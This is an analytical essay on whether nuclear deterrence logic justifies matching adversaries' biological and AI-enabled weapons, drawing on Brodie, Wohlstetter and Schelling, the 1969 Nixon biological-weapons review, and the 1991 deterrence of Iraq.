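# Nuclear Deterrence Logic Applied to Biological and AI-Enabled Weapons, and the Case for Matching Adversary Capabilities

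## What nuclear deterrence requires

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation that the attacker can neither escape nor prevent. American strategists worked out most of its theory between 1946 and the early 1960s, as the United States lost first its monopoly on the atomic bomb and then its safety from Soviet bombers and missiles. Governments and analysts have since applied the same reasoning to other weapons, including biological weapons and, more recently, weapons that depend on artificial intelligence. When a rival acquires one of these capabilities, the practical question is whether a state becomes safer by matching it with the same kind of capability. People who argue that it does often cite the Cold War, in which each superpower built what the other had and neither attacked the other. How far that precedent supports them depends on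 why nuclear deterrence worked, if it did, and on whether biological and AI-enabled weapons meet the same conditions.

Biological weapons are living organisms, or toxins that organisms produce, that an attacker releases to kill or sicken people, animals or crops. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans developing, making and holding them. Official language tends to group these weapons with other biological dangers. Al Mauroni (2021), in *Addressing Biocrises After COVID-19*, notes that "biological threats" has become a catch-all for natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. Deterrence applies only to deliberate attacks, because a natural outbreak or an accident has no hostile decision-maker whom a threat could sway.

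AI-enabled weapons are a looser group that includes autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each one; cyberattacks run by AI systems; and AI-assisted targeting, in which software analyzes sensor data and proposes targets to commanders. Much of the strategic argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which would not itself be a weapon. If only one state had it, that state might use it to disable an enemy's command systems or speed up its own weapons research, and so gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other states. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute compares that possibility with a slower one, in which AI takes years or decades to change the balance of power, as electricity did.

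### Punishment and denial

Deterrence means keeping coercive power in reserve so that an adversary decides not to act. Christopher McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, a primer from the think tank Defense Priorities, distinguishes it from compellence, which aims to make an adversary act. The political scientist Glenn Snyder (1959), in *Deterrence by denial and punishment*, divided deterrence into two types. Deterrence by denial prevents an act by making it unlikely to succeed, for example through a well-defended border or a population with good vaccines. Deterrence by punishment, also called cost imposition, threatens harm greater than the gains, and it can work even when the defender cannot stop the attack. The difference matters for weapons that cannot be traced to their user, because punishment requires identifying the attacker, while a vaccine protects people regardless of who released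 the pathogen.

Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes. According to Mauroni, the defender has to show that the capability exists, that its use is credible in the circumstances, and that the attacker will probably fail or suffer. The victim of a threat must also believe that compliance will avert the pain, a less obvious requirement that the economist Thomas Schelling put at the centre of his account in *The Diplomacy of Violence*. An adversary that expects to suffer whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

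A simple inequality shows how these pieces fit together. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and not a model that anyone has fitted to data. An attack pays when

(1 − d)G > a·r·C

where G is the attacker's gain from success, d the chance that defence denies that gain, a the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, r the chance of retaliation once it has done so, and C the cost that retaliation imposes. Denial works on the left-hand side, by raising d. Punishment works on the right. All five quantities are the attacker's own estimates, which may be wrong.

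No defence can be relied on to stop a nuclear attack on a well-armed rival, so d = 0. Suppose the gain G is 100, the cost of retaliation C is 1,000, a = 0.99 and r = 0.9. The attacker then weighs a gain of 100 against an expected cost of 0.99 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 891, and deterrence holds by a wide margin. Because C is ten times G, the combined chance of identification and retaliation could fall to one in ten before the attacker broke even. A very large C can therefore offset a lot of doubt about a and r, but not an unlimited amount.

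### From the atomic bomb to the second strike

Bernard Brodie (1946) was the first strategist to reason this way about the bomb, in *Implications for Military Policy*, published within a year of Hiroshima. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, had called it a weapon for aggressors and said that surprise and terror were part of its nature. Brodie answered that this was true only if the aggressor had no retaliation to fear. A state that destroyed its enemy's cities and then lost its own would suffer more, even in victory, than Germany had just suffered in defeat. Retaliation didn't have to be certain, because a good chance of it, or a belief in a good chance, would be enough to deter: "The prediction is more important than the fact." The military establishment had existed to win wars, but Brodie wrote that "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert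 them." The first step was to guarantee retaliation in kind, meaning with the same class of weapon.

Brodie called the argument that a victim might not know who had attacked it "almost too preposterous to be worth answering". He reasoned that attacks grow out of open hostility and that, with only two or three first-rank powers in 1946, the main suspect would be obvious. This reasoning is political and does not depend on the physics of the bomb. It is weaker wherever there are many suspects or hostility is hidden.

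He wrote when only bombers could deliver a bomb over long distances. The hydrogen bomb and the intercontinental missile then changed the problem. The hydrogen bomb was so destructive that even an inaccurate missile could wreck its target, and Schelling observed in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005) that this made intercontinental missiles economical. Missiles cut the time between launch and impact to minutes. Together, the two inventions raised the possibility that one side could destroy the other's bombers on the ground and so remove the threat of retaliation. The change came fast enough to surprise good analysts. In 1956 the physicist Patrick Blackett wrote that a hydrogen warhead small enough for an intercontinental missile seemed unlikely, but two years later it was common knowledge that such missiles would carry them.

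Albert Wohlstetter worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. His essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) disputes the view that nuclear weapons deter automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and missiles, and the Americans only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Rovere assumed that the American bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the ten bombers stood at ten separate places, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, each would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack that the Russians could aim at it. In the terms of the inequality, r falls from 0.9 to roughly one in 100,000, and the expected cost of attacking falls from 891 to about a hundredth of a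 point.

What counts, then, is the ability to strike second. Wohlstetter broke it down into six hurdles, and a retaliatory force must clear them all. It must

1. run safely and affordably in peacetime;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. receive a decision to retaliate, over communications that still work;
4. reach enemy territory;
5. get past active defences such as fighters and anti-aircraft missiles;
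6. destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

Weapons that met one requirement of deterrence well often met another poorly. Missile submarines were hard to find but also hard to send orders to. Large, scattered forces survived better, but they cost more and raised the risk of accidents. Protecting the force simply by adding more weapons looked hopeless. A squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps $500 million over five years, and a single unanswered enemy missile costing $16 million might destroy it. After allowing for misses, the cost ratio favoured the attacker by about ten to one. Wohlstetter concluded that deterrence was feasible but would take continuous effort.

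Both superpowers acquired a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear forces that survive an enemy's first attack, by putting missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. This created what strategists call mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. When it began is a matter of judgement. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university course outline, describes a delicate balance from 1953 to 1961, then a period of American superiority, and mutual deterrence only from 1968.

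### Why stability matters more than balance

When two nuclear powers can obliterate each other, the balance between them is stable only if neither can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Neither side then gains by striking first during a crisis, a condition called crisis stability. Schelling (1960, reissued 1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, used the Old West to explain why. The revolver let either man kill the other, but it did not ensure that both would die, so each had a reason to draw first and to fear that the other would. Two nuclear powers with exposed forces are in the same position.

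The inequality above leaves this out because it assigns waiting a value of zero. A leader who fears an attack must also count the expected loss from waiting. With the numbers already given, striking first yields 100 − 891 = −791, which is worse than waiting unless the leader thinks an enemy strike, with its loss of 1,000, is at least about 80 per cent likely. If the enemy's forces are so exposed that r is only 0.3, striking first yields 100 − 297 = −197, and a suspicion of about 20 per cent is enough to make it the better choice. When weapons are easier to destroy, a much smaller fear can therefore start a war, even if neither side has become more aggressive.

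Fear of this kind can also feed on itself, as Schelling (1958) set out to show with a formal model in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. In the version he published in the book, each side chooses how readily its warning system will treat a signal as a real attack. A more sensitive system catches more real attacks but also produces more false alarms, and every false alarm means launching a war by mistake. When one side makes its system more sensitive, the other becomes more likely to suffer a mistaken attack and does the same in response. Both end up worse off, in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. If the two sides were equally likely to launch a deliberate attack and had to accept identical systems, they would do best in this model with no warning system at all.

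In Schelling's analysis, a missile that can hit a city but not another missile is a stabilising weapon, because it can punish an enemy but not disarm one. Schelling compared two such forces to an exchange of hostages between ancient rulers who hated each other, though in the nuclear case the hostages are whole populations.

### Parity and sufficiency

By this reasoning, deterrence does not require parity, meaning rough equality between rivals in a class of weapon. Sufficiency means having enough weapons to destroy the rival after absorbing its best attack, and once a state can reliably do that, further warheads add little. In the illustration, doubling C to 2,000 raises the attacker's expected cost from 891 to 1,782, but 891 already far exceeded the gain of 100. Brodie made this point in 1946, writing that it would make relatively little difference if one power had more bombs than the other.

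Wohlstetter warned that ten bombs might not be enough because they might not survive an attack, though this is sometimes read as disagreement. The essay also explicitly criticized matching. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Washington hurried to place Thor and Jupiter missiles with its European allies in response. Wohlstetter argued that they would add little to deterrence. The bases were so close to the Soviet Union that it could hit them with perhaps 50 to 100 times the explosive power it could deliver across an ocean. The liquid fuel made launches slow, and joint control with the host government would make them slower. Missiles that could not survive an attack were useful only for striking first, and the Soviet Union might reasonably see them as preparation for a first strike. Wohlstetter did grant that matching an enemy's technology has value for prestige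 and for reassuring allies, which are real benefits but separate from deterrence.

Numbers still matter in one respect, which an example from Schelling illustrates. Suppose a state can deter an attack only if 100 of its missiles would survive, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the state's.

| Missiles the defender holds | Missiles the attacker must fire to leave fewer than 100 |
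|---|---|
| 200 | just over 200 |
| 400 | more than 800 |
| 800 | more than 2,400 |

When each side has 200 missiles, a slight lead could be dangerous, but an attacker facing 800 would need three times as many to pose the same threat. Larger arsenals can therefore be more stable than small ones, which complicates the case for disarmament. A state with 800 missiles can also let its rival build twice as many without losing its deterrent, so deterrence doesn't always require parity. These figures assume that each attacking missile destroys at most one target, and they would change for a weapon that could find and disable many at once.

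### The counterforce objection

Many American planners never accepted that sufficiency was enough, because they doubted that its threats would be believed. Threatening to destroy an enemy's cities amounts to threatening suicide if the enemy will then destroy one's own. Such a threat may be credible in answer to an attack on the homeland, but Soviet leaders might doubt that an American president would lose Washington to save Berlin. If they did, nuclear stalemate might leave them free to fight a conventional war in Europe, a possibility that theorists call the stability–instability paradox. The planners' remedy was counterforce, which meant aiming at the enemy's weapons instead of its cities, with enough accurate warheads to limit the damage it could do in reply. In their view, superiority was worth having because it made threats believable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance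 of Terror*, an introduction to Wohlstetter's essay, similarly held that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal".

McCallion gives the usual reply that no state can be confident of destroying every warhead a major nuclear power holds, and that a few surviving warheads are enough for catastrophe. Trying to destroy them all also pushes the rival to build more and to keep its forces ready to launch sooner. This is an instance of the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions make others less safe and prompt them to arm. Leaders in real crises have also shown little faith that nuclear war can be controlled. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy resisted advice to strike anti-aircraft missile sites in Cuba because he worried less about the strike itself than about the fourth and fifth steps of escalation that might follow.

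The reply is strongest between large arsenals. Scott Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that Russia and China have secure second-strike forces but North Korea's arsenal is small and vulnerable, so counterforce strikes backed by missile defences might limit what it could do in a war. Warheads are also much more accurate than they were in the Cold War. Sagan also favours targeting military forces and leaders because this is more lawful than targeting civilians and an adversary may find the threat easier to believe. These points bear on which targets to threaten, but they do not support the case for equal numbers. Much of the American demand for superiority came from the promise to defend allies, and *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, judges that deterring a Soviet attack on the United States itself never required very much.

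### Did it keep the peace?

The great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945, and McCallion credits this largely to nuclear weapons. Wars between nuclear-armed states have been rare and small; McCallion's main example is the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan. The inference is natural but hard to test, because there was only one Cold War and we can't observe how it would have gone without nuclear weapons.

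*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* questions whether history supports the theory of Schelling and his colleagues, who feared surprise attack, accidental war and runaway arms races. They took their examples from Pearl Harbor and July 1914, but historians now tend to see both as the outcome of political decisions. Japan's attack followed months of American demands that both governments knew might lead to war, and most historians no longer think that mobilisation timetables dragged Europe into the First World War. The Cold War record also fits the theory poorly. The superpowers reached an informal settlement in Europe in 1963, while the United States still had a large nuclear lead. Under it, West Germany would not get nuclear weapons and Moscow would drop its demands on West Berlin. Relations got worse in the 1970s, after the two sides had signed treaties to preserve the nuclear balance.

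This evidence suggests that political settlements were partly responsible for the peace that strategists attribute to weapons. It does not show that deterrence failed, but it weakens any argument that a new arms race will be safe because the last one was.

### The conditions to test

However well nuclear deterrence has worked, its logic depends on features of nuclear weapons and of the states that hold them. Other weapons may lack some of those features.

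The victim has to know who attacked with enough confidence to respond. This is called attribution, and it is a in the inequality. Cold War theorists mostly took it for granted. Schelling mentioned the problem in a footnote, citing the Australian scholar Arthur Lee Burns on the danger that a mischievous third party might start a war between two rivals through "an overt act of ambiguous authorship". An attack using a pathogen or hostile code could be such an act.

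The ability to retaliate must survive an attack, and the retaliation must come in time to matter. A nuclear explosion is obvious at once, but in biological defence, according to Mauroni, "early warning" means learning of a release 24 to 48 hours after it has happened. An attack through AI might target the communications that carry the order to retaliate, which are the third of Wohlstetter's hurdles.

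Each side needs to know roughly what the other can do, because an unknown capability cannot deter. This knowledge also calms fears, and Schelling argued that a state with no plan for a surprise attack should not want to keep that secret. In 1949, American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test. According to the Modern War Institute essay, nothing similar is likely to reveal the arrival of a superintelligent system, which even its makers might be slow to recognise.

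Deterrence also requires a clear line that the adversary knows it must not cross. Using a nuclear weapon crosses such a line. It is much less obvious how severe a cyberattack would have to be to cross one, or at what stage a rival's research programme becomes a threat that justifies force.

Finally, the theory assumes few actors, each with something to lose. Brodie had two or three great powers in mind, all with cities to lose. Private companies lead AI development, and some publish their models for anyone to use. Among states, Sagan worries about dictators surrounded by yes-men, though he thinks deterrence can survive an irrational leader if institutions can restrain that leader. Terrorist groups have no cities to threaten, but Mauroni holds that threats of retaliation can still deter them because their leaders also weigh what they stand to lose.

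## Matching in kind: the biological weapons debate of 1969

In 1969 the United States had to decide whether to keep a biological arsenal it justified mainly as an answer to a Soviet one. The officials debating it knew the theory of nuclear deterrence, and they asked many of the same questions about a weapon their own government had already built. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, called their work the first thorough review of the subject at the presidential level. Most of the papers are now public, including minutes of the meeting at which the military argued to the president for matching Soviet capabilities.

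### What the arsenal was for

The American programme began during the Second World War to counter possible Axis attacks and continued after 1945 with the Soviet Union in mind. Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, a collection of government documents with a short commentary, argues that each superpower needed chemical and biological weapons as a credible deterrent against the other's. In Mauroni's view, these weapons were still needed alongside nuclear weapons because they offered a buffer between conventional and nuclear war. Without them, a president responding to a biological attack might have to choose between a reply that was too weak and one that started a nuclear war.

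The United States kept biological weapons for more than deterrence. President Eisenhower had changed the policy so that the government could consider using chemical and biological weapons in a general war, with the president's approval. By 1969 the United States had renounced the first use of lethal biological weapons but, according to a National Security Council staff summary from that October, had kept the option of using incapacitating ones first. Incapacitating weapons are meant to make people too ill to fight without killing most of them. A purely retaliatory arsenal would not need that option. The staff thought it offered a significant advantage only against an unprepared enemy with no way to escalate, and gave "third world" countries as the example.

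### The review

The review began with a request from Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense. On 30 April 1969 Laird asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for an immediate study of chemical and biological warfare. As Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, recounts, Laird expected criticism of these programmes to grow. Kissinger ordered the study on 28 May in National Security Study Memorandum 59, usually shortened to NSSM 59. An interdepartmental group delivered its report on 10 November, and the National Security Council met to discuss it eight days later. For biological weapons, the council had four options:

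1. keep a full capability, with both lethal and incapacitating weapons;
2. keep incapacitating weapons only;
3. keep only research and development, for both offence and defence;
4. keep only research and development for defence, with enough offensive work to guard against technological surprise.

Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, supported the fourth.

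No one at the National Security Council meeting knew much about the Soviet arsenal they were supposed to match. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, came prepared to tell the council that American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions was "very limited". The council's staff judged that almost any industrial nation could produce biological weapons, but knew of none that considered them important to its security. Nixon opened the meeting by calling the subject difficult and unpleasant, and after Helms's briefing he said he hoped they knew more about American weapons than about Soviet ones. With so little known, parity was hardly a usable goal. The Joint Chiefs argued for having some ability to retaliate, whatever the Soviet Union had.

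### The Joint Chiefs' case

General Earle Wheeler, their chairman, told the council that the main value of the biological programme was deterrence. If deterrence failed, the United States would have a modest ability to retaliate. A biological attack would call for a massive conventional or nuclear response, and Wheeler warned that a nuclear one risked further nuclear escalation. An enemy might therefore doubt that a president would order a nuclear response.

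This argument deserves to be taken seriously because, under the inequality from the previous section, a weaker weapon can deter better than a stronger one if the attacker thinks its use is much more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker expects to gain 100 from a limited biological attack and sees a 90 per cent chance of being identified. Nuclear retaliation would inflict a loss of 1,000, but the attacker thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the president would order it. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, which is less than the gain, so the threat fails to deter. Now suppose that the victim can also reply in kind, which would inflict a loss of only 200 but which the attacker considers 60 per cent likely. Even without the nuclear threat, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.6 × 200 = 108, just enough to deter the attack.

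Wheeler also had a practical case for the programme, which the Chiefs saw as a cheap hedge against a catastrophe. It cost $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems, and about 80 per cent of it was research, development and testing. It was the only such programme in the non-communist world, so no ally could make up for its loss. The facility at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days, but reactivating it after a closure would take two to three years. During that time, a rival that kept or built an arsenal in secret would have the advantage, and the United States had no good way to verify what its enemies possessed.

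Wheeler drew his historical evidence from chemical weapons. He said no country had ever begun using them against a nation that also had them. Italy had used gas in Africa, and Egypt had used it in Yemen, against opponents who could not reply in kind. (The minutes name Somalia as Italy's victim, but the main one was Ethiopia.) Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran in the 1980s also fit the pattern. According to Howard's *Nuclear Weapons are the Only Weapons Suitable for Strategic Deterrence by Punishment*, a student essay from King's College London, Iran started its programme in response to those attacks, so Iraq was not attacking a country that could already retaliate with gas. Howard nevertheless cites the attacks as proof that deterrence in kind is unreliable.

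The pattern is suggestive, but the evidence is weak. There are few cases, and countries with chemical weapons often had other ways to retaliate, which may have restrained their enemies instead. The First World War also shows that matching does little once fighting has started, since both sides kept using gas for years after both had it. And biological weapons act more slowly than gas, which takes effect within minutes or hours.

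### Retaliation that arrives too late

That difference in timing was the most distinctive objection to a biological deterrent. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, told the council that a disease might take two weeks to incubate and that retaliation would take another two. The National Security Council staff had attributed the delay to detecting the attack, delivering the counterattack, and waiting for the enemy's population to fall ill. They concluded that retaliation in kind "could not be timely or effective" and would probably achieve no military objective.

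The delay also favours the side that attacked first. It knows what it has released and when, and can protect its own troops and people before the reply comes. Even a fully believable threat may therefore be too weak to deter it. In the illustration, if these precautions reduce the attacker's loss from a biological reply from 200 to 50, its expected loss falls from 108 to 27 and the attack becomes worthwhile again.

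Officials did accept matching for nerve gas. The main military reason for keeping it was that a quick reply in kind would force the attacker to fight in the same masks and heavy protective clothing that it had forced on American troops. The staff questioned this, because the attacker might have to wear protection anyway. But the argument at least identified a battlefield effect that would come soon enough to matter, and nobody at the meeting offered an equivalent for biological weapons.

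According to the minutes, which Mauroni reprints, Laird said that chemical weapons were necessary for deterrence but that "BW [biological warfare] does not have a deterrent quality". He had told Kissinger that morning that it was not a strategic weapon either. Laird headed the department that owned the arsenal, but he also had a reason to separate the two programmes. He believed that opponents of biological warfare tended to turn against chemical warfare too, and he feared that the United States was about to lose its chemical capability.

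### Control and the nuclear alternative

The critics also doubted that anyone could control or predict the effects of these weapons. DuBridge said that scientists did not know how a disease would spread and could not rule out an epidemic. This uncertainty weakens retaliation because commanders cannot plan around a weapon whose effects they cannot estimate, and a leader may hesitate to order an attack that could spread disease to neutral countries or back home.

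*Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, disputes this part of the official case. It says the American programme had reached fruition after 25 years, and argues that field trials had shown the weapons could kill on a large scale. If so, the government overstated their unreliability. Such trials are less able to answer the objection about control, because a test on a range reveals little about how an epidemic would develop among millions of people.

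Even a reliable biological weapon would have been worth keeping only if it added something to the nuclear arsenal. The first argument for giving up biological weapons in the briefing paper that Kissinger sent to Nixon was that nuclear forces already deterred the strategic use of such weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government on arms control, had explained the reasoning to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in closed session on 30 April, the same day that Laird asked for the review. *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, the published version of that testimony, pointed out that disease does not damage missiles, so the survivors could launch everything they had, both in the days before people began to die and afterwards. In the terms of nuclear strategy, a biological attack leaves the victim's second strike intact, so the incubation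 period undermines a surprise attack as well as a reply in kind.

Senator Stuart Symington asked how the victim of a biological attack would know who was responsible. Meselson admitted that it might not know, but said the attacker would have to consider that the United States might identify it, or simply assume it was responsible, and would still have all its nuclear weapons. Symington then raised the possibility of a smaller attack, perhaps on crops, followed by an argument about who was responsible. Meselson agreed that limited attacks were more realistic. He applied the claim that biological weapons were "useless and foolish" only to major strategic threats between nuclear powers.

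That concession weakens the case against the Chiefs, because a nuclear threat is least believable against a limited and deniable attack. But a biological arsenal doesn't solve this problem, because a reply in kind also needs a known attacker. The National Security Council staff thought that the United States was unlikely to detect a clandestine attack or the attackers, and that little would help apart from public health measures and perhaps better warning devices.

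Some officials raised a further objection to matching in the debate over chemical weapons, and it also applies to biological ones. They argued that a nuclear threat would be more credible if the United States had no chemical weapons, because an enemy could not then hope for a milder reply. If the United States keeps an arsenal for retaliation in kind, an enemy may think it can start a limited exchange and keep it limited. The Chiefs saw this intermediate option as an advantage because it spared the president a nuclear decision. Who was right depends on how a particular enemy reads a particular president, and neither side had evidence on that.

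### The danger of a cheap equaliser

Meselson has traced his main argument against biological weapons to a 1963 visit to Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland, where an officer told him that they would be cheaper strategic weapons than nuclear ones. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview given at the age of 94, Meselson recalls concluding that this was a reason to get rid of them. He asked what would happen if anyone could make a hydrogen bomb for a dollar. He reasoned that the United States had an interest in keeping strategic weapons expensive, because it could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not. Developing a cheap alternative would help remove that advantage.

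The argument holds even if biological weapons are useful to some states. Meselson testified in the Senate that they held certain advantages for small or poor countries without nuclear weapons. When Senator Clifford Case asked whether such a country might use them as a deterrent against a first strike, Meselson said yes. A biological arsenal could therefore be worth having for a weak state but not for the United States, and the American choice would affect how many weak states wanted one. Meselson had opened the testimony by saying that American policy could have an important and possibly decisive effect on whether others held back.

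It is uncertain how much this argument influenced Nixon. Meselson and Kissinger were friends from Harvard, and Meselson sent Kissinger papers on the subject after Nixon's election. Meselson remembers the argument as unbeatable, but the interview contains errors, including one that credits President Reagan with a missile-defence proposal from the Nixon years. Kissinger's briefing paper for Nixon lists the nuclear deterrent, the problems of control, the legal and escalatory risks of first use, and the protection that research gives against surprise, but not the danger of encouraging other countries. In public, Nixon came closest to the argument when he said he hoped the American example would contribute to peace and understanding.

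### Why the Chiefs gave way

Wheeler stopped defending the biological programme before the meeting ended. After DuBridge questioned its value, Wheeler said, "We don't feel as strongly about BW as about CW", meaning chemical warfare, and asked for a minimal programme of research, development and testing directed at defence. This was close to the fourth option, which only the Chiefs had declined to support.

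He gave no fuller explanation, but the rest of the debate suggests one. The Chiefs cared more about chemical weapons. Officials generally agreed that the Soviet Union was ahead in these in Europe, and the Chiefs wanted to keep stocks there. Laird, their civilian superior, was ready to give up biological weapons partly to protect chemical ones. The armed services may not have valued the biological arsenal much anyway. Meselson told Statecraft that Fort Detrick had great trouble interesting any of them in its weapons, because commanders could not predict the effects. He attributed the Chiefs' resistance to a general dislike of setting precedents.

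### The decisions of November 1969 and February 1970

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would renounce all use of biological weapons, whether lethal or incapacitating, and confine its work to defensive research. He asked the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of the existing stocks, and he supported the principles of a British draft treaty that led to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The renunciation was unilateral and required no Soviet concession.

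The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which set out the policy in more detail, allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents where needed to design defences and required the CIA to keep monitoring other countries' programmes. It also kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed, but extended the ban on first use to incapacitating chemicals. Nixon therefore accepted matching for chemical weapons and rejected it for biological weapons on the same day.

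The decision left out toxins, which are poisons that living things produce but that chemists may also be able to make. The Chiefs wanted to classify them as chemical weapons so that the United States could keep them. Meselson recalls that the State Department wanted to renounce them all, and that Kissinger proposed a compromise to ban toxins made by organisms but allow those made by chemists. In February 1970 Nixon renounced both kinds. Meselson had written a paper for Kissinger with a section on the president's authority and credibility, which used a question from a newspaper editorial about how Nixon could renounce biological weapons and then accept botulism. According to Meselson, Kissinger later told him that this was the only part that mattered to the president.

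Politics shaped the earlier decision too. Wampler describes an administration under pressure from public criticism, which the Vietnam War had intensified. DuBridge had urged Kissinger to publicise any renunciation widely, to counter a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that former President Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it. Yet neither man mentions the decision in his memoirs.

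These motives help explain why the government held a review and made so much of the result. They explain less well why Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones. Chemical weapons were also deeply unpopular, especially after a nerve agent apparently killed about 6,000 sheep near an army test site in Utah. The strategic arguments explain the difference better, though biological weapons were also easier to give up because so few people inside the government would defend them.

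### What has changed since 1969

The objection that biological weapons were unreliable and hard to control depended most on the science of the time. Better knowledge could weaken it, and it may already have been exaggerated in 1969. The delay argument is more durable. Faster detection and a ready force could shorten the two weeks DuBridge allowed for preparing a reply, but an infection still takes time to develop, and the attacker can still protect its own people in advance.

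The Chiefs' point about rebuilding time also depended on the facilities and skills of 1969. If a country could now restart a programme faster, it would have less reason to keep one running as a hedge. Meselson told Statecraft that the main obstacle to acquiring biological weapons is the decision to have them, which suggests that closing a programme loses less time than Wheeler feared. This ease of acquisition also increases the danger of a cheap equaliser.

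The Chiefs were right about verification. The Soviet Union signed the BWC and secretly expanded its own programme. Wampler reports that a 1975 Senate investigation found that the CIA had also kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins, in violation of Nixon's order. But an American arsenal would not have revealed what the Soviet Union was hiding. Uncertainty about a rival is a reason to spend on intelligence and defence. It justifies matching the rival's weapons only if a reply in kind would deter the rival better than the weapons a state already has.

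The argument from nuclear deterrence depends more on which state is choosing than on biology. It applies to a state with secure nuclear forces and perhaps to allies who trust its protection. Meselson's answer to Senator Case implies that a state with neither nuclear forces of its own nor an ally's protection could reach a different conclusion by the same reasoning.

Some later writers have defended the old arsenal without proposing a new one. Mauroni calls it naive to think that a world without unconventional weapons would be safer, and criticises analysts who dismiss chemical and biological weapons and worry only about nuclear ones. He argues that these arsenals served a purpose in the Cold War. Howard considers biological weapons unreliable deterrents even against biological attacks. Anyone who wanted the United States to rebuild its biological arsenal would have to justify breaking or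 leaving the BWC and explain what a biological reply could achieve that the country's other forces could not.

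## Deterring biological attack without biological weapons

After Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the United States had to deter biological attack by other means. It has since joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also bars it from retaliating with chemical weapons. The remaining options are punishment with nuclear or conventional forces and denial through defences such as vaccines and masks. American governments have relied on both, but their confidence in punishment is based largely on one war.

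### The threat to Iraq in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and by January 1991 a coalition led by the United States was about to drive it out. Iraq had often used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and it had secretly built biological warheads for its Scud missiles. On 5 January, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein, warning him against using chemical or biological weapons, destroying Kuwait's oil fields, or carrying out terrorist attacks on coalition members. The White House published the letter a week later with the *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on President Bush's Letter* (1991). The letter did not mention nuclear weapons, but Bush wrote that if Saddam ordered any of these acts, "The American people would demand the strongest possible response."

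Secretary of State James Baker took the letter to Geneva on 9 January and met Iraqi foreign minister Tariq Aziz, who objected to its language and would not accept it. A chronology from the Institute for Palestine Studies records that Iraq's embassy in Washington refused it too. Baker also gave the warning in person, telling Aziz that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, Americans would demand vengeance and the war aim would grow from freeing Kuwait to removing the Iraqi regime. In his memoirs, Baker wrote that he had "deliberately left the impression" that such an attack could bring tactical nuclear retaliation.

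The nuclear part of the threat to Iraq was a bluff. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, compares the officials' memoirs. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote that nobody had proposed using nuclear weapons and that Bush had rejected the idea even as a reply to chemical or biological attack. They stayed vague in public because they saw no point in giving up whatever deterrence the doubt provided. Baker recalled that Bush thought threatening the regime itself was the best deterrent. General Norman Schwarzkopf went further than Bush, secretly proposing to tell Baghdad outright that a chemical attack would bring a nuclear one. A Marine general publicly promised "something worse, something terrible" and later admitted that he had made it up.

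Iraq did not use its chemical or biological weapons, and many officials and scholars concluded that the threat had worked. Senior Iraqis agreed, including Wafic al-Samarrai, a former head of military intelligence, who said that advisers had told Saddam a chemical attack would bring a nuclear reply. In 1995, after United Nations inspectors forced them to admit to the biological warheads, Aziz and other officials gave the same reason for not firing them. Sagan distrusts this testimony. By then Saddam could win sympathy abroad by posing as the victim of nuclear threats, and he looked better at home if he had held back to spare Iraq a nuclear attack rather than out of fear for his own survival. Iraq had also burned the oil fields and ordered terrorist attacks, two of the three acts that Bush's letter forbade.

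### What the captured recordings add

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces captured recordings of Saddam's meetings. *Why Saddam never used chemical arms* (Buch and Sagan, 2013) describes one from mid-January 1991, days after the Geneva talks. Saddam told his air force commander to have the germ and chemical warheads ready and named Riyadh, Jeddah and all the Israeli cities as targets. Iraq would fire them only "in the case we are obliged". Buch and Sagan conclude that he was saving them as a last resort, to deter a march on Baghdad or an American or Israeli attack with similar weapons. Neither happened, and the coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait.

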